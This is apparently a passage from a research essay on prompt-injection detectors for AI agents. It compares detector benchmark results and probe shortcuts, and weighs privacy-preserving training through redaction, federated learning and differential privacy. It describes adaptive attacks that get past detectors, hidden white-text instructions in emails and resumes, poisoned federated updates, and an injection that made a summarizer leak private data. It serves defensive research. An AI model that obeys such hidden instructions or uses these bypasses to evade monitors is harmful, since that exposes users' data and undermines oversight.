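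Other defenses did much worse against people than earlier tests had suggested. Meta trained its SecAlign model to resist injections, and attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks but 32% of the time with emails from LLMail-Inject. For GPT-5, the rate rose from at most 0.2% on earlier agent tests to about 23%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another contest, in which people attacked five defenses across 10 models. Dziemian and colleagues cite that work as evidence that attackers who adapt can easily bypass defenses with a reported attack success rate of zero.

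The same happened to Perplexity's first detector, which was trained on artificial attacks in realistic pages. Within hours, the security company Lasso was bypassing it 36% of the time with standard techniques, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. Lasso tested only the detector, which Perplexity designed as one of several layers of defense.

These failures show that defenses need more varied attacks than the older benchmarks contained. Contestants and security researchers exposed the weaknesses, so the failures aren't evidence that the attacks must come from customers.

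LLMail-Inject also tested whether a vendor can learn from one group of attackers and stop the next. For the second phase, the organizers blocked emails from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, and strengthened the other defenses. No contestant then got past the full set of defenses when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organizers changed several things at once, they can't tell how much the first-phase attacks contributed to this result.

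Their later comparison suggests that more examples weren't the main reason. The updated version of Microsoft's text detector caught only 49% of the working attacks from the second phase. TaskTracker, which looks for signs in a model's internal activity that the model has drifted from the user's task, caught more than 99% when the researchers ran it on newer models. Its training data hadn't changed. But they checked its false alarms on invented emails, so it might do worse on a real mailbox.

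Training on live attacks didn't stop adaptive attackers either. Zhang and colleagues used their new detector to protect a small Gemini model and let an automated attacker revise real injections up to 64 times per task. The detector blocked about 95% of the pages with the original injections. After the revisions, the attacker succeeded in 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. The detector helped more when the attacker had only eight attempts, lowering its success rate from 79% to 60%. When there was no attack, the detector reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

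Larger models did better without the detector, but they were also vulnerable to revised attacks. The original injections succeeded in 2% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.5% against GPT-5.5. With up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. They fell to 8% and 29% when the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than give a wrong answer.

The injections that Perplexity found on live pages were therefore weak as written. They became dangerous when a model revised them using feedback from the target, and a vendor can do this revision in its own simulator. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the search that started from these injections with one that started from invented ones, so we can't tell from their results how much the real ones helped.

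## What detector experiments show about the value of realistic data

Two papers from October 2026 give a better idea of what injection detectors lack. Liu tested published detectors on the kind of text agents read while working. Kale and Vishwanath changed only a detector's training data. Both papers used simulated applications with invented users, so neither can show what customer traffic would add. But they help separate the different things people mean by "realistic" data, some of which a vendor can produce without reading anyone's email.

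### Re-testing detectors on what agents read

Developers often choose an injection detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu tested 15 detectors on three benchmarks to check whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. AgentDojo simulates a bank, an office workspace, a travel service and Slack. τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. BIPIA consists of attacks inserted into emails, tables and programming answers, and has no agent.

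AgentDojo and τ-bench both list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls with no attacker and no language model, which produced 339 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the applications' data and repeated the calls. In AgentDojo, a "matched" set of attacks used three of the benchmark's standard wordings, and a "shifted" set used five others. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu took 62 from InjecAgent, another public collection, and put them in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

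A detector gives each text a score, and its operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in a benchmark, then measured how many attacks it caught. This prevents a detector from scoring well just by flagging almost everything. The test is still generous, because Liu chose the thresholds using the same harmless texts as the test, and 1% is ten times the false alarm rate in the earlier example of 10 million tool outputs.

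| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught, matched | AgentDojo attacks caught, shifted | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | False alarms on clean AgentDojo outputs at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
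| Sheltron | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but close to useless on AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order). The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, which could be chance with so few detectors.

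Changing the application hurt detection much more than changing the wording of the attacks within AgentDojo. Every detector in the table caught slightly more of the attacks with new wordings than of those with old ones, although two of the five new wordings were variants of an old one. Prismor's detection rate fell from 72% on AgentDojo to 15% on τ-bench.

False alarms followed a similar pattern. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. At the 30% rate, it would have stopped 69% of AgentDojo's tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and many were short confirmations like the password message described earlier. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks.

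These detectors had apparently learned too little about the format of tool output. A vendor can generate the missing training examples by running its own tools on invented accounts, since a confirmation message or a database record looks much the same for any customer.

### How far the training data explains the results

Only two of the detectors' developers have published enough for Liu to check what their detectors were trained on. Liu searched PIGuard's training set for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and clean texts, and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA intended for training and 31% of its clean emails, but none of the attacks in the test half, which were used for the 95.1% result. PIGuard was still trained on attacks of the same kind as the test attacks, inserted into the same kinds of text.

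PIGuard's training set also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, this time as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed the instructions in τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught those 53 52.1% of the time and the nine that were not in its training set 55.8% of the time. Nine instructions make a small comparison group, but the results show no sign that training on an attack's exact wording helped PIGuard catch it in an unfamiliar context.

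The proposal to keep only the white text from the law firm's email solves most of the privacy problem, but given that result, a detector may learn very little from the text alone. A developer would probably have to insert the text into a realistic search result or email before training on it.

Horizon-Labs trained its detector on public datasets, five of which contain injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attacks from the three test collections in those five. The detector still scored highest in the study on both agent benchmarks, and it needed no customer traffic to do so.

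Training data doesn't fully explain the results. Liu could detect only exact copies and may have missed paraphrased attacks. Horizon-Labs' model is also larger than PIGuard's and processes up to four times as much text at once, which could account for part of the gap. Two other detectors don't fit the pattern well. Sheltron's developers report training on agent-style data, but it caught only a fifth of the matched AgentDojo attacks. Meta reports no such data for Prompt Guard 2, which did reasonably well on both agent benchmarks.

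### How a detector can pass a test without finding the injection

Kale and Vishwanath studied linear probes, which, like PIShield, use a model's internal activity instead of the text. A probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the latest tool output contains an injection. This takes almost no extra computation, because the agent's model has already computed the numbers. Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath.

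Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless example. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Earlier work reported values of 0.93 to 0.98 for injection probes.

Kale and Vishwanath showed that a classifier can reach such values without reading the text. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from the same attacked runs as the injections, but from before the agent reached the injection or after it had moved on. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on seven numbers. Four described the position in the conversation, such as the number of earlier messages, and three gave the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs.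 The classifier scored 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. A classifier using position alone scored 0.80 to 0.86.

A probe with access to the same clues can learn to detect them instead of the injection. To prevent this, Kale and Vishwanath built several versions of the same moment. In one task, an agent opens a file containing a bill, where an attacker posing as the user has planted a formatted message.

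| Version | What the file contains at that spot | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The formatted message, asking for a bank transfer | Injection |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Injection |
| Clean twin | Only the bill | Harmless |
| Look-alike | The same formatting around a notice that a meeting has moved | Harmless |
| Harmless instruction | A plain request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop | Harmless |

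Against clean twins, the seven-number classifier dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75, because position no longer gave the answer away.

The researchers added clean twins, look-alikes, plain-text attacks and other moments from clean runs to the training data, and kept the harmless instructions for testing. They added roughly 2,000 examples to about 20,000, and the look-alikes in training used only 40 harmless sentences. The table gives the results for six open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. Each cell shows results for the same type of classifier at its default threshold, before and after the additions.

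| Model | Clean twins flagged, familiar applications | Look-alikes flagged, familiar applications | Clean twins flagged, new applications | Plain-text attacks caught, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 4% | 97% → 6% | 35% → 2% | 91% → 81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68% → 4% | 93% → 3% | 64% → 31% | 82% → 62% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% → 16% | 97% → 12% | 42% → 5% | 89% → 51% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 55% → 18% | 92% → 12% | 37% → 7% | 79% → 51% |
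| gpt-oss-20b | 41% → 25% | 93% → 16% | 30% → 3% | 93% → 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% → 27% | 98% → 9% | 67% → 6% | 90% → 53% |

In familiar applications, the false alarm rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on clean twins and from 92–98% to 3–16% on look-alikes. The probes still caught nearly all the plain-text attacks in those applications.

How closely the harmless examples matched the attacks mattered more than how many there were. Adding only clean twins, which are the same moments without the injection, cut the median false alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the runs cut it only to 45%. Customer logs rarely contain such twins because the agent reads an email either with the injection or without it, so even a vendor with full access to the law firm's mail would have to construct them.

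### What happened in new applications

For the columns on new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained each probe on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested it on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but the probes missed many more attacks. They caught a median of 58% of plain-text attacks, down from 89%. Training on three applications instead of two barely helped.

The loss is smaller for attacks that succeed. The researchers also set a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and counted only the attacks that had fooled the agent. The improved probes caught a median of 95% of these attacks in familiar applications and 82% in new ones, where the rate ranged from 69% on Gemma-4-31B to 94% on Qwen3-8B.

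Scores from a new application may be enough to make up for some of a detector's unfamiliarity with it. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple filter that counts words in the tool output. It caught 38% of successful attacks in new applications with a threshold from its training applications, and 87% with a threshold that flagged 1% of the new application's own normal outputs. Setting the second threshold requires no labeled attacks. A vendor could scan traffic, record the scores and discard the text, which might be possible even under zero data retention. This doesn't help every detector, though, since the same step lowered the improved probes' median from 82% to 74%.

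The harmless instructions are the closest match in either paper to the law firm's difficult mail. Even after the extra training, the probes flagged a median of 33% of them in familiar applications and 15% in new ones at the default threshold. A stricter threshold reduced the 33% to 12%, which is still far too high for the firm. But none of the probes had trained on such sentences, so a vendor might prevent many of these false alarms by training on invented examples.

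### What this implies about private data

Adding 40 invented sentences as negative examples removed most false alarms on one kind of look-alike, which is evidence against the need for customers' mail. But these negatives repaired a defect in synthetic data, which doesn't show that the repaired data is as good as real traffic. The clue about position came from the way AgentDojo is built, and Kale and Vishwanath point out that real traffic need not share it. Real traffic may also contain misleading clues that nobody has thought to construct negatives for.

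The weaker results in new applications support training on data from the application where the detector will be used. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a detector tuned on examples written by GPT-4. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on a collection of simple prompts and 0.57, close to guessing, on a version of AgentDojo. But AgentDojo is also synthetic, so the drop occurred between two synthetic datasets. The detector's training data lacked examples of agents at work, which a vendor can simulate. Private data is hard to replace when the application itself is private, like a bank's internal system, or when the detector struggles with how people at one firm write to each other.

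### Detectors that met real attacks

Real attacks can differ from what developers expect. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 resumes from the recruiting software company hireEZ, after removing personal details. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained only skills or experience and no instruction.

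The researchers tried three general detectors on 10,000 of the resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard caught 5% of the manipulated resumes and PromptArmor caught 7%. DataSentinel caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. The detectors failed largely because a hidden list of skills doesn't instruct the model to do anything, so it isn't a prompt injection in the usual sense.

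The researchers wrote rules that look for tiny or background-colored text and had GPT-5 judge whatever the rules found, rather than training on resumes. About 86% of the alarms were correct. The real resumes were valuable because they showed what applicants were doing and let people check the alarms. A similar rule might catch the white text in the law firm's email without any training on legal correspondence.

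Perplexity's detectors are the clearest case of training on live injections. For *BrowseSafe++*, the company's researchers trained a small text detector on the paired pages described earlier, with an extra penalty whenever an attacked page didn't score sufficiently above its clean copy. The detector raised false alarms on 1.4% to 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the format, and missed 2% to 8% of attacks. GPT-5.5, with only a written prompt, raised false alarms on 19% to 21% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5, also with only a prompt, raised them on 4% to 5%, but its accuracy implies that it missed at least a fifth of the attacks in some formats.

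This comparison shows the value of training on examples from the same collection as the test. It doesn't show that the examples had to be real, because the general models had no comparable training on artificial ones. Training on examples from the test's own collection can also make a detector look very good, as with PIGuard's 95% on BIPIA.

### What vendors learned from other safety classifiers

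No study appears to have compared the same injection detector trained on production traffic and on synthetic data. The nearest equivalent is about detecting harmful content. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. They trained it on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and finally 60,000 labeled samples of production traffic. They tested every version on production traffic.

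The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold loosens to catch more cases. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With production data also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
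| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The production samples helped in every category, with a large gain for self-harm. The self-harm result exaggerates their advantage over synthetic data, because OpenAI designed many of the synthetic examples to correct mistakes about hateful language. In the hate category, which is a fairer comparison, the synthetic examples added 0.134 and a slightly smaller number of production samples added 0.292.

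Even this doesn't isolate the value of real data, because OpenAI didn't test replacing the production samples with another 60,000 synthetic examples. The synthetic text also came from templates and GPT-3, which is much weaker at writing than current models. OpenAI found that adding a lot of carelessly labeled synthetic text made the classifier worse.

Unlabeled traffic was useful too. OpenAI used 100,000 unlabeled production samples to train the classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways. When the only labels came from public data, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. A vendor could therefore benefit from mail that no employee had read, though it would still need permission to store the mail and train on it.

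Anthropic's more recent experience suggests the opposite. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them largely on synthetic conversations and used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to set thresholds during development. It then ran the final system on a month of production traffic without letting it block anything. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, so its false alarm rate was no higher than that. This test required scanning the traffic but not training on it.

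Injections are probably a harder case, because office workers ask each other to forward files all day, whereas few ordinary users ask about nerve agents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a hard negative, such as a legitimate question about a famous data breach. That weighting is sensible when hard negatives are rare, but in a law firm's mailbox, ordinary messages are often hard negatives for an injection detector.

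Google trained these probes partly on user traffic, with personal details removed, and tested them on traffic from a different Google product. It didn't measure how much training on user traffic helped, but it found that a better design can replace some data. One standard probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. Training it on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. A redesigned probe trained only on short prompts did nearly as well overall.

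### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would be to train the same detector separately on each of four datasets of equal size. The datasets would need equally careful labels and the same proportion of clean twins and look-alikes. Otherwise, real data might produce better results only because the synthetic data was badly made.

| | Invented emails and files | Real emails and files |
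|---|---|---|
| Invented attacks | Fully synthetic | Synthetic attacks in customers' mail |
| Real attacks | Attackers' text in a simulated mailbox | Complete production examples |

Comparing the rows would measure the value of real attacks, and comparing the columns the value of real surroundings. The test data should come from later traffic at customers who contributed no training data, and should include applications that the detector wasn't trained on. It should also include attacks that customers or researchers found independently, not only ones that an older detector flagged.

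The harmless part of the test has to be large. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000, a researcher would have to see no false alarms in *n* harmless outputs, where

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 300,000

Software can score these outputs without anyone reading them, and people need to read only the ones it flags. So few of the outputs would contain real injections that the researchers would have to plant most of the attacks used to measure detection.

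Perplexity could run part of this experiment now. Its collection holds 32,187 pairs of pages with live injections and 6,488 pairs with artificial ones, all in the same format. It could train one detector on each kind, using the same number of pairs, and test both on live pages from later months. Because a model replaced the private details on the live pages, this would measure the value of real attacks but not of the real content around them.

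Testing the effect of real surroundings requires real mail. A vendor could use its own employees' mailboxes, but their correspondents would have the same data protection rights as the surgeon who wrote to the law firm, and a software company's mail may not resemble a lawyer's. A law firm could also run the comparison on its own systems and report only the error rates. If real mail made a large difference even with invented attacks, vendors would be losing more from not having access to harmless correspondence than from not having access to attacks.

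## Training on traffic without collecting it: redaction, federated learning and differential privacy

A vendor may be able to learn from the law firm's mail without keeping a readable copy of it. The firm could mask personal details before sharing an email (redaction), or train the detector on its own computers and share only the result (federated learning). The vendor could also add enough random noise during training that no single email has much effect on the finished detector (differential privacy). However, these techniques sometimes hide the details that reveal an attack.

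### Masking names and addresses

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details in text so that other software can mask them. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the firm could mask an email before sending it anywhere. The filter labels every token in a single pass, then joins neighboring labels into passages. It has eight categories: private people's names, physical addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

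OpenAI (2026) reports in the filter's model card that, on a synthetic multilingual benchmark, the filter found 98% of the personal details, counted by token, and 94% of what it marked was correct. On a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations, which is closer to the firm's mail, it found 80%, and only 41% of what it marked was correct. The 41% somewhat understates the filter's accuracy, because that collection counts only the questioner's details as personal, so marking anyone else's counts as an error. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the collection's training examples, both figures rose to 96%.

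Even a small error rate matters in a long email. If the filter catches each detail 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will mask all ten details in an email 82% of the time. At 80% per detail, this falls to about 10%. The filter also depends on nearby clues. In another of OpenAI's tests, it found 86% of details that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", but 58% of details that appeared alone, as they might in an attached spreadsheet.

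### What masking leaves in and takes out

In its announcement, OpenAI demonstrates the filter on an email about a product launch. The filter removes the names, phone number and launch date, but the email still reveals that the company is planning a launch. The surgeon's email would likewise still describe the patient's injury and his opinion of her case. The hospital's lawyers would learn a great deal from it, and it could still fail the legal test for anonymity. OpenAI cautions that the filter is not an anonymization tool.

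Masking can also remove the evidence of an attack. Suppose the white text tells the agent to send the client's file to a stranger's private email address, and a genuine message asks it to send the same file to the partner's private address. Masking may replace both addresses with the same placeholder. The developer would then train the detector on identical sentences with opposite labels.

Replacing the details with invented ones, as Perplexity did with its web pages, works better than masking them. The replacements have to preserve relationships, so an outside address should become another outside address, and a colleague's address another colleague's. The firm knows which addresses belong to whom, but the vendor often doesn't. Invented details also keep a detector from learning that placeholders mean a text is safe, which could happen if the harmless examples came from masked mail and the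 attacks from simulations.

Attackers who disguise their text also make redaction harder. When OpenAI spelled out personal details in the phonetic alphabet, only 27% of what the filter marked was correct, partly because words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names. The filter might therefore mask part of an injection written this way. OpenAI warns that excessive redaction can remove context that reviewers need, so someone should check that the attack is intact before a developer trains on it.

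### Training at each customer

Federated learning leaves the emails with the customers and moves the detector instead. Each round has four steps:

1. The vendor sends the current detector to every participating customer.
2. Each customer trains its copy on its own labeled emails.
3. Each customer returns the new weights, but not the emails.
4. The vendor averages the weights and uses the result to start the next round.

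*Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) tested federated learning on 509 prompts, labeled by hand and with simple rules. An existing model converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector used logistic regression to turn these numbers into a probability of an attack, as the linear probes described earlier do.

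Jayathilaka divided 407 training prompts among three simulated customers, with different proportions of attacks. After 10 rounds, the shared detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, as did a detector trained on all 407 prompts in one place.

A tie at 100% doesn't show whether federated training sacrifices any accuracy, because the test was too easy to reveal a difference. It was also small. After no false alarms on 51 harmless prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below

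1 − 0.05^(1/51) ≈ 5.7%

At that rate, a service that screened 10 million tool outputs a day would raise about 570,000 false alarms. The attacks in the study were prompts that a malicious user might type, not instructions hidden in someone else's email. Jayathilaka presents the study as a proof of concept and expects real attacks to be harder to detect.

### What the updates reveal, and who labels the attacks

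The weights that a customer returns can reveal the data used to train them. Suppose the customer trains a logistic regression detector for one step on one email with embedding *x* and label *y* (1 for an attack, 0 for harmless), and the detector predicts an attack with probability *p*. The step changes the weights in proportion to (*p* − *y*)*x* and the constant term in proportion to (*p* − *y*), so dividing the first change by the second gives *x* exactly. The vendor could then compare *x* with the embeddings of sentences it suspected the email contained. Training on many emails at once makes this information harder to recover, but not necessarily impossible.

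Secure aggregation hides each customer's update from the vendor. In one version, each pair of customers agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel when the vendor sums the updates, so the vendor learns only the total. Jayathilaka didn't use secure aggregation or differential privacy, and writes that sensitive deployments would need such protections.

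Hiding individual updates from the vendor also makes sabotage harder to notice. An attacker who became a customer could submit updates that teach the detector to ignore the wording he uses in his attacks, and the vendor couldn't inspect those updates individually.

Each customer also has to label its own examples. If a customer's agents read 10,000 tool outputs a day and one in a million contains an injection, the customer will receive one attack every 100 days on average. Someone there has to notice it, and a small firm may have nobody to search its agents' records.

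Harmless mail is much easier to label. The firm could mark all its mail as harmless and, at the same assumed rate, be wrong about one text in a million. It could also insert the vendor's invented attacks into copies of its own emails and keep the originals as clean counterparts. The firm would then know every label without finding a real attack. This would teach the detector how lawyers write to each other, but not any new attacks. Jayathilaka's experiment didn't test this arrangement.

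### How differential privacy limits the effect of one email

Secure aggregation protects an update on its way to the vendor, but the finished detector may still retain traces of an email. Differential privacy limits those traces, but it doesn't by itself stop the vendor from collecting the emails, because in the ordinary version the vendor holds all the training data and adds the noise itself. The firm's emails stay private from the vendor only if the vendor combines differential privacy with something like federated learning.

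The usual method restricts how far each example can push the model's weights at every training step, then adds random noise. A training procedure is differentially private if it satisfies

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M is the training procedure, including its random noise.
- D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one record, such as one email.
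- S is any set of models that training might produce.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller value gives stronger protection but requires more noise.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit doesn't hold. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually make it much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

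For the law firm, let S be all the detectors that would block the white-text attack. Suppose that training without the planted email produces such a detector with a probability of 0.05. If the vendor adds the email and sets ε to 1, the probability can rise to at most

e¹ × 0.05 + δ ≈ 0.136 + δ

The guarantee means that even with the attack in the training data, the vendor would have at least about an 86% chance of getting a detector that misses it. If one email reliably taught the detector to block the attack, someone could use membership inference to tell that the email was probably in the training data.

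The limit loosens when the data contains several similar attacks. For *k* records, e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε), and the δ term grows too. The table leaves out δ and uses the same starting probability of 0.05.

| Similar attacks in the data | Highest chance of blocking at ε = 1 | Highest chance at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 6.1% |
| 3 | No limit from this formula | 6.7% |
| 10 | No limit from this formula | 13.6% |
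| 30 | No limit from this formula | No limit from this formula |

A vendor could therefore learn from an email that an attacker sent to 200 law firms, but hardly at all from one written for a single firm. Generating 500 paraphrases of that one email wouldn't help, because training on them as separate records would give the email more influence on the model than the vendor promised to allow.

### What models learn in practice

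The formula sets an upper limit on what a model can learn, and the model may learn much less. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. Without privacy protection, Gemma 2 could reproduce 47% of the details it had seen 5 times and 88% of those it had seen 10 times. With differential privacy at ε = 5, no model reproduced any of them in 9,600 attempts, even those repeated 50 times.

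At ε = 5, the formula in the earlier example would set no limit even for a single record, so the noise suppressed far more than the guarantee required. The noise also cut Llama 3.2's accuracy from 79% to 47% on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another. But the experiment is a harsh comparison for an injection detector, because reciting an exact phone number is harder than recognizing a general kind of request.

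Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found a similar pattern with facts. A fact had to appear several times in the training data before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. Under stricter privacy budgets, the model didn't learn the fact even at the much higher frequencies they tested.

Google trained its VaultGemma language model from the start with differential privacy, at an ε of no more than 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) reports that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one 1,024-token training passage, but can generally supply one that appears in many. The model performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. An injection detector has a much narrower job, so it might lose less performance.

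### Protecting a whole customer

Protecting each email separately isn't enough for the firm's client, because her name and injury may appear in hundreds of emails. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together when developers can tell which data belongs to which user. If the same approach were applied to business customers, D and D′ would differ by everything the law firm contributed.

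Protecting whole customers instead of single emails makes the limit on learning stricter. If an attacker sends the firm 40 versions of the same email, they count as 40 records under email-level protection but as one under customer-level protection. At ε = 1, customer-level protection keeps the chance of blocking the attack at or below about 13.6%, however many versions the firm receives. The detector can learn the attack only if the attack reaches several customers.

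If the white text identifies nobody, the vendor could train on it without noise and use differential privacy only for the surrounding mail. Despite the noise, the detector would still learn common hard negatives such as "Please forward the signed settlement," which lawyers at thousands of firms write. It would not learn an expression that only one firm uses, so it might keep flagging that expression.

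### Whether Clio's summaries would reveal a rare attack

Vendors can also study traffic through summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. A model first summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model describe the rest. Another model then removes any description that contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

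The attack on the law firm would probably disappear in the first step. The summary would describe a user's request for recent emails about a dispute, and it would include the white text only if the analyst had asked about instructions in tool outputs. Even then, a campaign could go unreported if it produced too few similar conversations. Anthropic hasn't published the minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 as an example. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

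The gap may widen, because Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users for future studies, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). It decided this after outside auditors traced one group to a popular open-source project, though they couldn't identify any users.

Anthropic describes a separate version of Clio for safety work in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* A small number of authorized staff can link this version's results to individual accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, it has no minimum group sizes and includes some API traffic, but leaves out certain customers with zero data retention. It could still miss a rare attack, because it may place one strange conversation in a large group of ordinary ones.

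Clio is more promising for reducing false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged but that Claude judged harmless, and found resume advice and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. With the same method, developers might find that an injection detector keeps flagging harmless requests to forward settlement documents, and could then write hard negatives on that subject.

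Anthropic has used a similar approach to make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. Employees quoted by Willison said the company looks at the topics of conversations, then hires people to write examples and generates synthetic ones, without training on the conversations. This could also work for common types of legal correspondence, though the examples would lack whatever the summaries left out.

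A model that summarizes traffic is exposed to any injections in it. Annamalai and colleagues showed on a local copy of Anthropic's Clio that injections could make it reveal another user's private information. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but extremely difficult.

### Deployed systems and contracts that forbid training

Some companies already use these techniques on real user data, though mostly for purposes other than detecting prompt injection. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes how Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard fine-tunes a model on users' text with differential privacy. OpenAI uses a version of Privacy Filter in its own work. Google has released the tools it used for VaultGemma, as described in Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*. For prompt injection, the closest example is the detector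 that Perplexity trained on live web pages. No vendor appears to have announced an injection detector trained on business mail with federated learning or differential privacy.

None of these techniques clearly avoids a training ban like the one in Anthropic's business contract.

| Technique | What the vendor receives | Effect of a ban on training |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The email without the masked details | Still applies, because the rest is customer content |
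| Federated learning | Updated weights | Arguable, because the customer does the training |
| Differential privacy alone | The whole email | Still applies |
| Summaries like Clio's | Descriptions of groups | Doesn't apply to the summaries, though confidentiality terms may limit their use |

The uncertainty about federated learning matters little in practice, because the firm would have to install the software and label the emails, and it could give permission to train at the same time. OpenAI's promise about connected Google accounts is harder to get around because it covers anything derived from the data, including a masked email and probably weights trained on it, at least if OpenAI used them in a generalized model.

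Federated learning has a clearer advantage over redaction under zero data retention. A vendor that masks an email and keeps the result is still storing part of a prompt, but if the firm trains on its own copy, the vendor doesn't need to store any text. The firm would still need assurance that the weights it returns don't reveal its mail. If differential privacy provided that assurance, the shared detector would again learn very little from an attack that only this firm had received.
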